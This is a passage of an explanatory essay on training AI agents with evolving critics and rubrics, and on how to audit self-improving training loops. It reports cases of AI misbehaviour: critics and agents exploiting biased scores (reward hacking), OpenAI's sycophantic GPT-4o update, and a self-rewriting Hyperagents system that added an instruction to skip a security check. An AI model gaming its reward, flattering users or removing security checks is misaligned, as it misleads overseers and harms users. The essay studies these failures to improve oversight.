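A critique that raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95 receives a reward of ln(0.20/0.15), or 0.288, while one that raises it from 0.10 to 0.15 receives ln(1.00/0.95), or 0.051. Simple subtraction would give 0.05 in both cases. Li and colleagues reward the first critique more because the last flaws in a nearly perfect attempt are usually the hardest to find. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the reward is -0.288. The 0.1 added to each score's distance from 1 keeps the reward finite when the new attempt is perfect.

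GRPO weakens this effect. All eight critiques concern the same first attempt, so they share the same starting score, and that term disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The formula then affects only the relative spacing of the new attempts' scores. Suppose three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. With simple subtraction, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 counts a quarter as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.9. With the logarithm it counts 63% as much, so training pushes the critic more strongly toward advice that leads to a perfect result. On pass/fail tasks, the formula doesn't change the advantages.

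When Li and colleagues replaced the formula with simple subtraction, the agent's score fell from 90.03 to 86.69 on the shopping task and from 82.88 to 78.55 on the science task. They expected the formula to matter most where agents come close to full marks, as on the shopping task. The shopping score did fall more with a second model, but in this comparison the science score fell more.

The whole method took 11% to 25% more time than training without a critic, mostly because the agent has to read the critiques.

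### What happened when the critic stayed fixed

Li and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen critic, leaving everything else unchanged, to test whether updating the critic matters. The table compares the results with those of ordinary GRPO, which uses no critic. WebShop is the shopping task, ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, SciWorld simulates science experiments, and DeepSearch consists of questions that require several searches. All scores are out of 100.

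| Task | Qwen3-4B: no critic | Frozen | Updated | Qwen2.5-7B: no critic | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 |
| ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 |
| SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 |
| DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 |

The updated critic did best in every row. The frozen critic still helped on WebShop and DeepSearch, and on ALFWorld it helped one model and hurt the other. On SciWorld it lowered both models' scores by about 9 to 11 points compared with having no critic. Li and colleagues suspect that in complex tasks the agent follows irrelevant advice too closely and that its mistakes then compound over many steps.

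This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staleness. ECHO's critic and agent start as copies of the same general-purpose model, so the frozen critic had apparently never learned to write critiques for these tasks. Some of the gap may therefore come from this lack of training rather than from staleness. A fairer test would train a critic on the early agent, freeze it and compare it with one that kept learning. The training curves partly support the staleness explanation, since on WebShop the frozen critic looked strong at first and fell behind later.

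Another experiment shows that the updated critic remained useful. Agents sometimes do better on a second attempt just because they get another chance, so Li and colleagues compared new attempts with and without a critique. On WebShop, attempts with a critique improved on the original by 6.54 points early in training and 7.54 points late in training, compared with 0.81 and 0.23 points for attempts without one. The advantage of a critique also grew slightly on SciWorld.

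The critic's advice also became more specific during training. By Gemini 2.5 Pro's classification, the share of WebShop critiques giving general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share identifying a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%. Early critiques mostly explained how to operate the environment, and later ones addressed planning and reasoning.

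### When every answer passes

A rubric can stop helping an agent improve even if none of its verdicts are wrong. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives an example with two answers to a multiple-choice question about the angular momentum of a hurricane, one of which assumes that the storm rotates implausibly fast. An untrained language model wrote a rubric with criteria for repeating the chosen letter as instructed, reasoning step by step, using the right formula and keeping to the question. Both answers met every criterion and scored 15, so an agent could learn nothing from comparing their scores.

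After training, the same model's criteria included whether an answer worked out the rotation from the wind speed and the storm's radius. The better answer now scored 53 and the other 24. Some of the new criteria were weak, though. One required only that the answer mention central pressure or wind speed, which an agent could satisfy by adding a sentence.

DynamicRubric, the method behind this example, uses a model to write a new rubric for each prompt based on the agent's eight current answers. A second, frozen model checks each answer against the rubric's yes-or-no questions, and the answer's score is the weighted share of questions marked yes. The model that writes the rubrics is rewarded for questions that separate the answers. The reward for each question is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that pass. This is 0.25 if four of the eight answers pass, about 0.11 if only one passes,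 and zero if they all pass.

Rewarding separation alone does not tell good answers from bad ones, because changing every yes to a no would reverse the ranking without changing the reward. DynamicRubric therefore adds an anchor, a collection of prompts with seven already ranked answers each. The rubric writer sees only the agent's current answers, so it cannot tailor its questions to the ranked ones. The system then applies the rubric to the ranked answers and gives a higher reward if the scores follow the known order.

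On six benchmarks that compare critics' choices with known preferences, the full method averaged 58.1% accuracy. Without the anchor it averaged 56.9%, and without the separation reward 52.7%. Removing the anchor may have lowered accuracy so little because the model already had instructions to write questions for which a yes meant a good answer. The test covered only one stage of training, so it does not show what would happen over many rounds without an anchor.

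The researchers also compared training the rubric writer on the agent's old and current outputs. They first trained a rubric writer on the original agent's answers and used it to train the agent. They then continued training one copy of the rubric writer on the original agent's answers and another on the improved agent's answers. The copy trained on the improved agent's answers improved more, and further training on the old answers sometimes made the other copy worse. Because both copies received additional training, this is better evidence for staleness than ECHO's experiment with a frozen critic.

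The refreshed rubric writer also produced larger gains than the earlier version on all four writing and conversation benchmarks when used to train the improved agent further. That comparison is less controlled because the refreshed version had trained for longer. A language model graded the benchmark responses, and the experiment covered only one refresh.

### Updating against checkable results

Tian and colleagues tie their critic's updates to whether the agent's final answer is correct. ARCO writes three criteria for each step the agent takes, such as whether a search targets the right person, and scores the step between −1 and 1. The critic's training doesn't need labels for individual steps, because it pushes the sum of the step scores towards 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and towards 0 if it doesn't.

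Two precautions keep this training stable. During the first few passes through the data, the agent learns only from the final result, which gives the critic time to adjust before its scores affect the agent. A KL penalty also keeps the wording of the criteria close to the original critic's. Without it, the critic could replace its criteria with meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores.

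The answer key limits what the critic can learn. If the agent fails after four steps, the scores 0, 0, 0, 0 satisfy the rule, but so do 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, because both sets add up to 0. Only comparison with many other attempts can show which steps were at fault. If the agent guesses the founding year correctly without searching, its single step gets all the credit, so training pushes the score for guessing towards 1. This weakness comes from the final-answer check, so an updated critic still has it.

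ARCO answered more questions correctly than every method it was compared with, across three question sets and two models, but the margins were small. With Qwen3-4B on 500 questions from one set, it answered 42.8% correctly and the next best method 41.0%, a difference of nine questions. Using three fixed criteria instead of new ones for each step lowered the result to 38.0%. This supports adapting the criteria, but the comparison did not test a frozen critic.

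### Does the grounding carry over to subjective tasks?

For Kimi K2, a language model released in 2025, Moonshot AI kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers. The company also used this critic on open-ended tasks, hoping that better judgement on checkable tasks would improve its judgement on open-ended ones.

Some skills probably do carry over. A critic that learns to recalculate figures in mathematics problems may also recalculate the figures in a report. But checkable tasks can't correct a preference that never affects whether an answer is right, such as a preference for a formal tone. They could even strengthen a bias towards length, if correct solutions to hard problems tend to be longer than wrong ones.

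The DynamicRubric paper reports that agents trained on open-ended tasks also got better at mathematics, science questions and programming. This is weak support for Kimi K2's approach, because it concerns agents rather than critics and shows transfer from open-ended tasks to checkable ones, not the reverse. A builder can test whether refreshing the critic on checkable tasks improves its judgment of open-ended ones by asking the observer to compare open-ended outputs, then checking whether the critic agrees with those choices more often after the refresh. If agreement rises on mathematics but not on essays, the improvement has not carried over to the critic's assessment of essays.

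For subjective tasks, the anchor has to come from people. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a critic that judges whether a chatbot's replies sound human. Domain experts agreed unanimously on only about half of the replies. One expert might find a short reply cold, while another found it tactfully restrained. Lin and colleagues treat such disagreements as legitimate. The critic had to match the experts where they agreed, but otherwise it only had to give a judgement that people would consider reasonable.

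They started with 50 conversations the experts had judged. Language models wrote a rubric to explain these judgements, compared its scores with the experts' and revised it wherever the scores differed. To keep the rubric from overfitting to individual cases, they removed the conversation that had prompted a revision and kept the revision only if it also resolved similar disagreements elsewhere. Because the rubric had a length limit, each addition had to replace existing text.

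GrowLoop also addresses changes in the observer's own standard, which rises as chatbots improve and people expect more of them. Retraining the critic on the agent's new outputs cannot reveal these changes, so people have to supply new judgements. Lin and colleagues add these when the standard shifts. They have not yet trained an agent with the resulting critic, so it is unclear how reliable the rubric would remain when an agent is optimised against it.

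### Matched to the agent, but not to the observer

The main objection to updating a critic is that it can learn to help the agent achieve the wrong goal. ECHO rewards the critic and the agent with the same external score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if this score is biased or incomplete, the critic may learn to exploit its flaws, and the agent may learn to do the same.

ECHO's instructions make this more likely because they require the critic to treat the official score as correct and final. On SciWorld, for instance, an agent that completes a main step out of order receives a failing score. The order may not matter to a scientist in some experiments, but the critic must still explain to the agent why it was wrong. The same instructions make the critic useless for detecting errors in the scoring program.

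The DeepSearch results may already show mild misalignment between the critic's feedback and the observer's evaluation. ECHO improved quickly on DeepSearch early in training, and Li and colleagues suggest that this was because the critic was correcting the format of answers, to which the scoring program is very sensitive. Those corrections are useful to an observer who needs that format, but part of the measured improvement is worth little to one who only wants the right facts.

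Updating also does not stop a critic from exploiting its judge. If the judge favours long summaries, the critic can always ask for more context. The agent follows this up-to-date advice and each revision scores higher than the last, but the observer is no better off. Retraining a critic on its own earlier labels has a similar limitation. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, for example, could not learn to find a flaw that all its analyses missed.

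Wang and colleagues warn that an agent and a critic that adapt to each other without outside grounding can collapse into shared shortcuts. Their example is URPO, which trains one model as both agent and critic. Training on the model's own rewards often failed to produce a reliable critic, and the model also needed human preference data. Wang and colleagues conclude that such data are a strict prerequisite. Results from one method can't establish that, but they are consistent with the failures of ungrounded self-training described earlier.

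Wang and colleagues describe a study by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation. The benefit depended on how the researchers combined old and new data, and shrank with each round. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, find a similar levelling-off across many systems in which two or more parts adapt to each other.

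Some methods instead train the critic against the agent, so that the agent tries to get high scores while the critic tries to recognise the agent's tricks. Wang and colleagues consider this a promising way to repair blind spots without new human labels at every step. But it requires a standard for what counts as a trick, or the critic may learn to penalise whatever is typical of the agent's writing, including real improvements.

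### Who checks the last critic?

A builder who doubts a critic can add a meta-critic to assess it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an early example, in which one model answers prompts, grades its answers and then judges those grades. The model trains on both the grades and the judgements of them, so it can improve as a critic as well as an agent. But because the same model fills all three roles, an error about what makes an answer good can affect all of them.

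More recently, DynamicRubric used a separate model, GPT-4.1, to check whether training had improved its rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared rubrics from before and after training on 200 prompts and picked the later ones 64.3% of the time overall. Their advantage was largest for being specific and for responding to the differences between answers. This is a useful second opinion, but it does not establish that the observer would prefer the new rubrics, and the paper says that such checks cannot replace large-scale human validation.

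Zong and colleagues describe a system called RQGM in which agents and critics change together, and a third component uses feedback from both to guide their next changes. That component also needs a standard for deciding which changes are good, as would any fourth component added to supervise it.

Extra layers can correct some errors without ending this regress. Suppose a critic misjudges 20 of every 100 outputs. Ten are slips, and ten come from a misconception that the meta-critic shares. If the meta-critic corrects 70% of the slips and causes no new errors, 13 errors remain. A second meta-critic with the same abilities leaves about 11. Adding more of these meta-critics never brings the number below ten, because they all share the misconception.

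The regress ends when somebody compares a verdict with evidence that the models' opinions can't change. This evidence could be the result of running a program, a measurement in the original trial report or the observer's own judgement. A meta-critic can reduce this work by letting people concentrate on the verdicts it disputes. They also need to check a random sample of undisputed verdicts, because the meta-critic won't dispute errors it shares with the critic. If nobody can check any of the critic's verdicts on a kind of task, adding another model doesn't make the critic trustworthy on that kind of task.

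### When and how to refresh the critic

ECHO updates its critic at every training step, whereas DynamicRubric alternates between improving the critic and improving the agent. Continuous updating makes sense when a program supplies the reward and the builder trusts that program. For subjective tasks, working in stages is safer because the observer can test each new critic before the agent learns from it.

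Before each stage, the builder samples the agent's current outputs and looks for signs that the critic needs attention. The table lists the main signs and a suitable response to each.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with critiques score no better than repeated attempts without them | The advice is stale, or the agent cannot use it | Try critiques that the observer has approved; retrain the critic if those help |
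| The critic gives all answers to a prompt nearly the same score | The criteria are too easy, or the answers are equally good | Ask the observer to compare the answers; refine the criteria if they differ, and use harder prompts if they don't |
| The critic and the observer rank current answers differently | The critic has become misaligned | Stop training the agent on it and collect new verdicts |
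| The observer now judges old outputs differently | The observer's standard has changed | Collect new verdicts and revise the instructions or rubric |

The new training set should consist mainly of the agent's current outputs, both a random sample and the ones the critic scored highest, with enough sound work to keep the critic from becoming too strict. It should also include some old failures, because the agent could repeat a mistake that the critic no longer detects. Zong and colleagues describe systems that replay past failures or keep earlier opponents in training so that the model can still handle them.

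The anchor should be a reviewed check if the task has one, and the observer's rankings or verdicts if it doesn't. When informed people reasonably disagree about outputs, the builder can leave those outputs out of the training set instead of training the critic on one person's taste. Labels from another model can supplement these anchors, but they can't show whether the updated critic is closer to the observer's evaluation.

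The builder must keep some of the observer's new verdicts out of the critic's training and use them to compare the old and new versions. Suppose both critics judge 400 held-out outputs. The new one is right on 30 that the old one misjudged and wrong on 18 that the old one judged correctly. This puts it ahead by 12 outputs, or three percentage points, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The builder should collect more verdicts before concluding that the new critic is better. The new critic should also do no worse on the old failures, and its rate of missed flaws should not rise merely because it has become more lenient.

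Replacing the critic also makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare. Zong and colleagues recommend testing current components against earlier versions. In this case, the builder would have both critics score outputs from both agents, as in this invented example:

| | Old critic's average score | New critic's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| New agent | 6.1 | 7.5 |

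Each critic scores the new agent only 0.1 or 0.2 points higher than the old one. The rest of the loop's recorded increase from 6.0 to 7.5 comes from the new critic giving higher scores to the same outputs. The observer's verdicts on both agents' outputs would show whether even the small improvement is real.

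## Auditing a running loop and deciding when to stop

A critic's feedback can drift from the observer's evaluation between refreshes. An audit compares the running loop with evidence the loop did not produce. The builder has to decide what to watch continuously, how many of the observer's verdicts to collect at each checkpoint (a saved version of the agent), and which results should end the run.

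### Signs of divergence

The clearest sign that the critic is misaligned with the observer is that the critic's scores keep rising while the observer's scores on held-out prompts stay flat or fall. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the scores used by a loop for accepting changes rose while external correctness declined. Other signs require fewer observer verdicts or none, but each can appear when nothing is wrong and can miss some failures.

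| Sign | Innocent explanation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's score rises and the observer's stays flat | Too few verdicts to show a real gain | Losses on prompts unlike the held-out ones |
| The critic disagrees more and more with a judge kept out of training | The second judge cannot assess the agent's new and better work | Errors that both models share |
| Outputs get longer | The tasks need fuller answers | Reward hacking that leaves length unchanged |
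| Outputs become more alike | The agent has settled on the right answer | The same mistake in varied wording |
| The critic gives every answer to a prompt the same score | The prompts have become too easy | Wrong answers that still earn different scores |

The last sign is a fall in reward variance. RAGEN, an earlier study of agent training, proposed using reward variance to diagnose collapse, but *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) treats it as only a partial signal. Variance falls both when an agent repeats one wrong answer and when it has mastered the prompts.

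A judge kept out of training is most useful for deciding which outputs the observer should read. If it agreed with the critic on 85% of output pairs at the start and now agrees on 70%, one of them has become less reliable. The observer can find out which by assessing 50 of the disputed pairs. The judge's verdicts must not influence the agent's training or the choice of checkpoint, or the judge becomes another proxy.

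*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) points out that a flat score may mean the agent has no more to gain, or that the benchmark can no longer measure its progress. The paper's training loop changes benchmarks when scores stop rising. This may reveal gains the old benchmark missed, but changing the benchmark, like replacing the critic, makes earlier and later scores hard to compare.

### What a loop cannot detect from inside

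A loop that trains an agent to write summaries might have either of two observers. One wants every technical term explained, and the other wants summaries that specialists can skim. If training removes the explanations over many rounds, the agent gets worse for the first observer and better for the second. Every output, score and alarm inside the loop is the same in both cases, because the loop receives no information about the observer after the start. It will therefore either raise a false alarm for the second observer or miss the decline for the first. A stronger critic would not help, since it would have the same information.

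Giving the critic examples of the observer's verdicts at the start reduces this problem, but the argument still applies to anything those examples don't settle.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no procedure can determine, for every change a system might make to itself, whether the change is an improvement. This limit is more abstract and matters less to a builder, because it covers all possible programs, and testing can still settle many particular cases.

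Even an outside audit can fail if the written metric no longer captures what the observer wants. Suppose the metric counts a summary of a medical trial as flawed if it gives a wrong figure or claims more than the trial showed. The agent learns to qualify every sentence so heavily that no claim is too strong. Doctors can no longer find the result in these summaries, but auditors who apply the written metric will approve them, just as the critic does.

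Research on self-improvement mostly leaves aside whether the criterion is still the right one. Chen and colleagues say that their classification of the field takes the objective as given and does not record this. A builder can guard against an outdated metric by having the observer assess some outputs without the rubric, for example by saying which of two summaries they would use and why. If the observer keeps mentioning something that the rubric omits, the rubric needs revising before the loop continues.

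### How many verdicts an audit needs

Suppose the observer compares each of the agent's outputs with one from a fixed reference model. The agent's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. An earlier checkpoint won 60%, and the builder wants to know whether a later one has dropped to 55%.

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A test with 80% power detects a real drop of the chosen size four times in five. To achieve both, each checkpoint needs about this many verdicts:

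n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two win rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p = 0.60 and q = 0.55, n is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530. At five minutes per verdict, each checkpoint takes roughly 128 hours. The number of verdicts needed depends heavily on the size of the change.

| Win rates to tell apart | Verdicts per checkpoint |
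|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | about 95 |
| 60% and 50% | about 385 |
| 60% and 55% | about 1,530 |
| 60% and 58% | about 9,500 |

A small audit can therefore detect a collapse but not a slow decline. The builder needs fewer prompts if both checkpoints get the same ones, because prompts on which the checkpoints get the same result then add no noise. If the checkpoints' results differ on 20% of prompts, about 620 prompts are enough to detect the five-point drop.

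Comparing the two checkpoints directly needs even less data. Suppose one wins 60% of comparisons against the reference and the other wins 55%. If the observer's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first should beat the second in about 55% of direct comparisons. Distinguishing this from an even split takes about 750 comparisons, whereas testing each checkpoint separately against the reference takes 1,530 per checkpoint, or 3,060 in total. The builder should compare each new checkpoint with an early one as well as the previous one, because if each is only slightly worse than the last, no comparison between consecutive checkpoints will show the decline.

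### How a reused test becomes a training signal

After an audit, the builder naturally keeps the checkpoint that did best and continues from it. If the builder does this repeatedly with the same prompts, the test begins to shape the agent, even though no test answer ever enters the training data. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three ways in which a loop can then accept a change that is not an improvement:

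- **Selection within a round.** The best of several candidates is partly the luckiest. If 20 equally good checkpoints each receive 400 verdicts, and their errors are independent, the winner will look almost five percentage points better than it is.
- **Repeated testing.** Every test can give a wrong result. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.
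- **Adaptive dependence.** Later candidates build on earlier winners, which won partly because they happened to suit these particular prompts.

Fresh prompts in every round would remove only adaptive dependence, which arises when candidates are designed using earlier results from the same test. Standard statistical corrections account for selection and repeated testing, but they assume there is no adaptive dependence.

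Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, gives the part of the system that proposes changes only one piece of information from the test, which is the candidate that was accepted, if any. It withholds scores and individual results. REUSE also counts every sequence of decisions that could have occurred so far and divides a fixed error allowance among all the comparisons those sequences could lead to.

This quickly raises the standard of evidence. With eight candidates per round and a total error allowance of 5%, each comparison in the first round is allowed an error probability of about 0.0016. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, that limit falls to about two in a billion. On a 2,000-item test where a candidate and the current system differ on 20% of items, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises from 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points. A 10,000-item test would lower the tenth-round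 minimum to 2.9 points.

Sun and colleagues had a small language model propose changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. They ran each method 30 times, with 200 rounds per run. On a 2,000-item test, accepting the best-looking candidate led to an average of 13 acceptances per run, and 75 of the roughly 390 total brought no real improvement. The worst method had a false acceptance rate of 20.7%. REUSE accepted an average of 3.2 changes per run, and all of them were real improvements.

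However, the false acceptances did little harm in this experiment. The simple method ended with a gain of 7.04 points and REUSE with 7.02, and the reused test overstated the simple method's gain by only 0.43 points. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that reusing benchmarks often causes less overfitting than the theory allows. The task had known right answers, so the experiment doesn't show how REUSE would work with an observer's verdicts on language. REUSE's guarantee is most useful when a bad change is hard to undo.

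A builder can take the basic precaution without adopting the full method. The builder uses one set of prompts for routine checks and holds back a second set until an important decision. The people and programs that choose the next change learn only whether the agent passed the held-back test. Once they use detailed results from that test to decide what to train on, its prompts become development data, and the builder needs new ones.

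### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's audit failed in a way that is relevant to closed loops, although this was not one, since the training used feedback from real users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the signals available before the release. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive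 signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

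The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because their measures also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will score well in both training and the A/B tests. An audit therefore needs a measure that doesn't share the reward's bias.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy.

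The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

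When a release makes a tester uneasy, the builder can run a targeted test, since blocking every such release would be impractical. To test for sycophancy, the old and new models might each answer 100 prompts in which a user describes a bad plan, and the observer would count how often each model endorses the plan. That sample is large enough to detect a rise in endorsements from 40% to 60%.

### How A-Evolve-Training changed its target

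*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system at Amazon that responded to a similar divergence during training. The system trained a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight copies of a coding agent tried different training recipes, and another agent used the results to write the search instructions for the next round. People prepared the starting code but did not intervene afterwards.

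The system had two measures, an internal development score and the competition's public leaderboard. The table gives both for each round.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores rose together through the second round. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness, and raised its development score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall development score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one.

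A second experiment helped explain this. When the agents gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the development score for those puzzles fell but the leaderboard score did not, so equation puzzles were not limiting the leaderboard score. The instructions for the fourth round called for changes that might lower the development score but improve the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle. The final model scored 0.86, one point below the best human entry.

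Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the system, and the system did decide on its own to stop pursuing the development score. But people had written permanent rules that made the leaderboard authoritative and told the system to monitor the gap between the two scores. Without the leaderboard, the third round would have looked like a great success. The case is much stronger evidence for outside checks than for self-correction in a closed loop.

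Nobody has repeated the run, and the one-point gain in the last round could be noise. The system consulted the same leaderboard throughout, so the leaderboard became part of its search. A final test on puzzles not used in any decision would show how much of the gain was real.

### Whether an audited loop is still closed

In Schaul's closed system, the observer's assessment cannot affect the agent's learning. An audit that only records results leaves the loop closed. Once the builder uses an audit to change the reward, the critic or the training data, information enters from outside and the loop is no longer closed.

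Stopping the run is a borderline case of using outside information. In Schaul's mathematics example, the observer stops the system after it has found the proof, and stopping it then teaches the agent nothing. But a builder who looks at 20 checkpoints and keeps the one the observer prefers has used outside information to choose the final agent, even if training itself was closed. Researchers who report what a closed loop achieved should therefore explain how they chose the version they tested.

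Most real systems are open in this sense. Chen and colleagues call a system "human-on-the-loop" when an automatic signal drives improvement while people audit the results and control what is deployed. They place nearly all the papers they survey in this category.

Schaul argues at the end of his paper that if feedback and coverage remain adequate, only time and computing power limit how far a closed system can improve. This claim is about what is possible in principle, and it does not justify running a closed loop without audits. He expects people who actually build a superhuman system to "continually check" it.

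### Zenil's argument that self-training degenerates

A much more pessimistic view comes from Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. He models self-training as a series of rounds in which each new model learns to imitate a mixture:

training data = α × outside data + (1 − α) × the current model's outputs

If the share of outside signal, α, stays constant and the model can learn any mixture perfectly, each round closes a fraction α of the remaining gap between the model and the true data distribution. With α at 5%, less than 8% of the original gap remains after 50 rounds.

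Zenil describes two kinds of decay that occur without outside data. The first is a loss of variety. If the model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts and the next model learns from 500 outputs, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains it. A model that copies its training sample exactly will then never give that answer again. The second is drift. Every round adds a small random error, and without outside data nothing corrects these errors.

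Zenil's main claim is that the same decay follows if α gradually approaches zero, as he thinks it must in a system that becomes fully autonomous. This depends on random errors. Without them, the gap can still close as the outside share α approaches zero, provided the shares from successive rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, and the gap remaining after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of the original, which shrinks to zero. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and half of the gap never closes. If each round also adds a random error of constant size, drift grows without limit whenever α approaches zero, as Zenil says.

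The argument rests on other assumptions that a loop with a critic does not meet. Zenil's model imitates all of its own outputs, whereas a critic selects among them. His proof that variety declines also assumes that the model overfits its sample. Real models generalise, so they can still produce an answer that was missing from one round's data.

He adds that a closed loop can't gain information about the true distribution, since it can only process what it already has. That is technically correct, but it doesn't rule out useful progress. A mathematician who proves a theorem learns nothing the axioms didn't already imply, but the proof can still be very valuable to an observer.

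The argument does not apply to a formal verifier under Zenil's own definition, which counts a signal as outside if its correctness does not depend on the model's current behaviour. He explicitly includes outputs that an external verifier has validated. Lean meets this definition even when it runs inside Schaul's closed system, because the agent's training cannot change what counts as a valid proof. Schaul draws the boundary by whether new information enters the system, while Zenil draws it by whether the standard is independent of the model, so their accounts are compatible on the Riemann example.

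Escaping the collapse result does not guarantee improvement, though, because the loop can still fail Schaul's coverage condition.

Zenil and Schaul disagree mainly about open-ended domains. Zenil argues that no perfect verifier exists for them, that a learned verifier is subject to the same collapse, and that an agent will exploit a fixed but crude one. Schaul hopes that many narrow games, each with a reliable scoring function, can replace a general verifier. Zenil's theorems don't settle this, because a scoring function written in code is independent of the agent, so a loop that uses it is not the self-imitating system he analyses. That independence doesn't ensure that the scores match what the observer wants.

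### How much outside signal is enough

No general minimum is known for the outside share, α. Based on Zenil's drift model, there may be no sharp threshold. If α is constant, the typical drift settles at 1/√(2α − α²) times the random error of a single round. That factor is about 2.3 when α is 10%, 7.1 when it is 1% and 22 when it is 0.1%. Cutting the outside share from 10% to 0.1% makes the drift about ten times as large, and how much drift is acceptable depends on the observer.

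Zenil cites work on training with synthetic data in which models avoided collapse as long as real data kept accumulating fast enough. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a study in which even a tiny share of synthetic data caused a form of collapse, which the study defined as the point where a larger training set stops improving the model. Both findings can hold, because a model can stop benefiting from more data without getting steadily worse. Neither finding carries over directly to loops in which a critic filters the outputs. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that choosing the best training data requires a reliable validation signal, which autonomous systems often lack.

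How many known answers a builder needs also depends on what the builder uses them for. Deciding when to stop can take very few. Shafayat and colleagues needed them for only 1% of the problems in their hardest training set.

In REUSE, only three of 200 rounds led to an acceptance. Recording which rounds those were, and which of eight candidates won each time, takes only about 29 bits, so the search got very little information from the test. The program still improved by seven points, but it had also learned from 50,000 correctly labelled training examples, which supplied plenty of outside information.

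Teaching a critic what the observer values takes more of the observer's verdicts, and the number needed probably varies by task. A builder can estimate it by running two copies of the loop, with one copy's critic trained on half as many verdicts. If direct comparisons between the resulting agents show no clear difference, the smaller number may be enough for a run of that length.

### When to stop

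The builder should write the stopping rule before the run begins, because a bad result is tempting to explain away after weeks of training. The rule should specify how often to audit, how large a drop ends the run, and which checkpoint to keep.

Audits also have to be frequent enough to catch changes that later reverse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a trial in which a small model, Gemma-3-4B, trained for 20 steps on programming problems. It solved none at the start, 32.8% around step 15 and none at the end. A builder who tested only the first and last versions would have concluded that training did nothing. About 20 test problems at each checkpoint would usually have been enough to detect a change this large. This was a single run. A program graded the answers, so a sudden collapse can happen without a misaligned critic.

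One workable schedule is to collect about 100 verdicts at every checkpoint, which can reveal a collapse, and to run a large audit at longer intervals and before anyone uses the agent. If a small audit raises an alarm, training should pause until the observer has judged a new set of prompts, because the verdicts that raised the alarm may have looked bad by chance.

Pausing can require less evidence than the usual standard of proof, because an unnecessary pause delays training, which then resumes from the same checkpoint. If the builder accepts a false alarm one time in five instead of one in twenty, detecting a drop from 60% to 55% takes about 880 verdicts per checkpoint instead of 1,530. Accepting a new version for use should still require stronger evidence.

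When an audit confirms that the critic has diverged, repairing the critic may not repair the agent. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can rewrite both a second agent and its own method of making changes. Researchers contaminated the benchmark with tasks that led the system to add a permanent instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark.

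The safer response is to return to the last checkpoint from before the divergence and discard the training data, rubrics and stored instructions the loop has produced since. This requires the builder to save the critic and all of these materials with the agent at every checkpoint.
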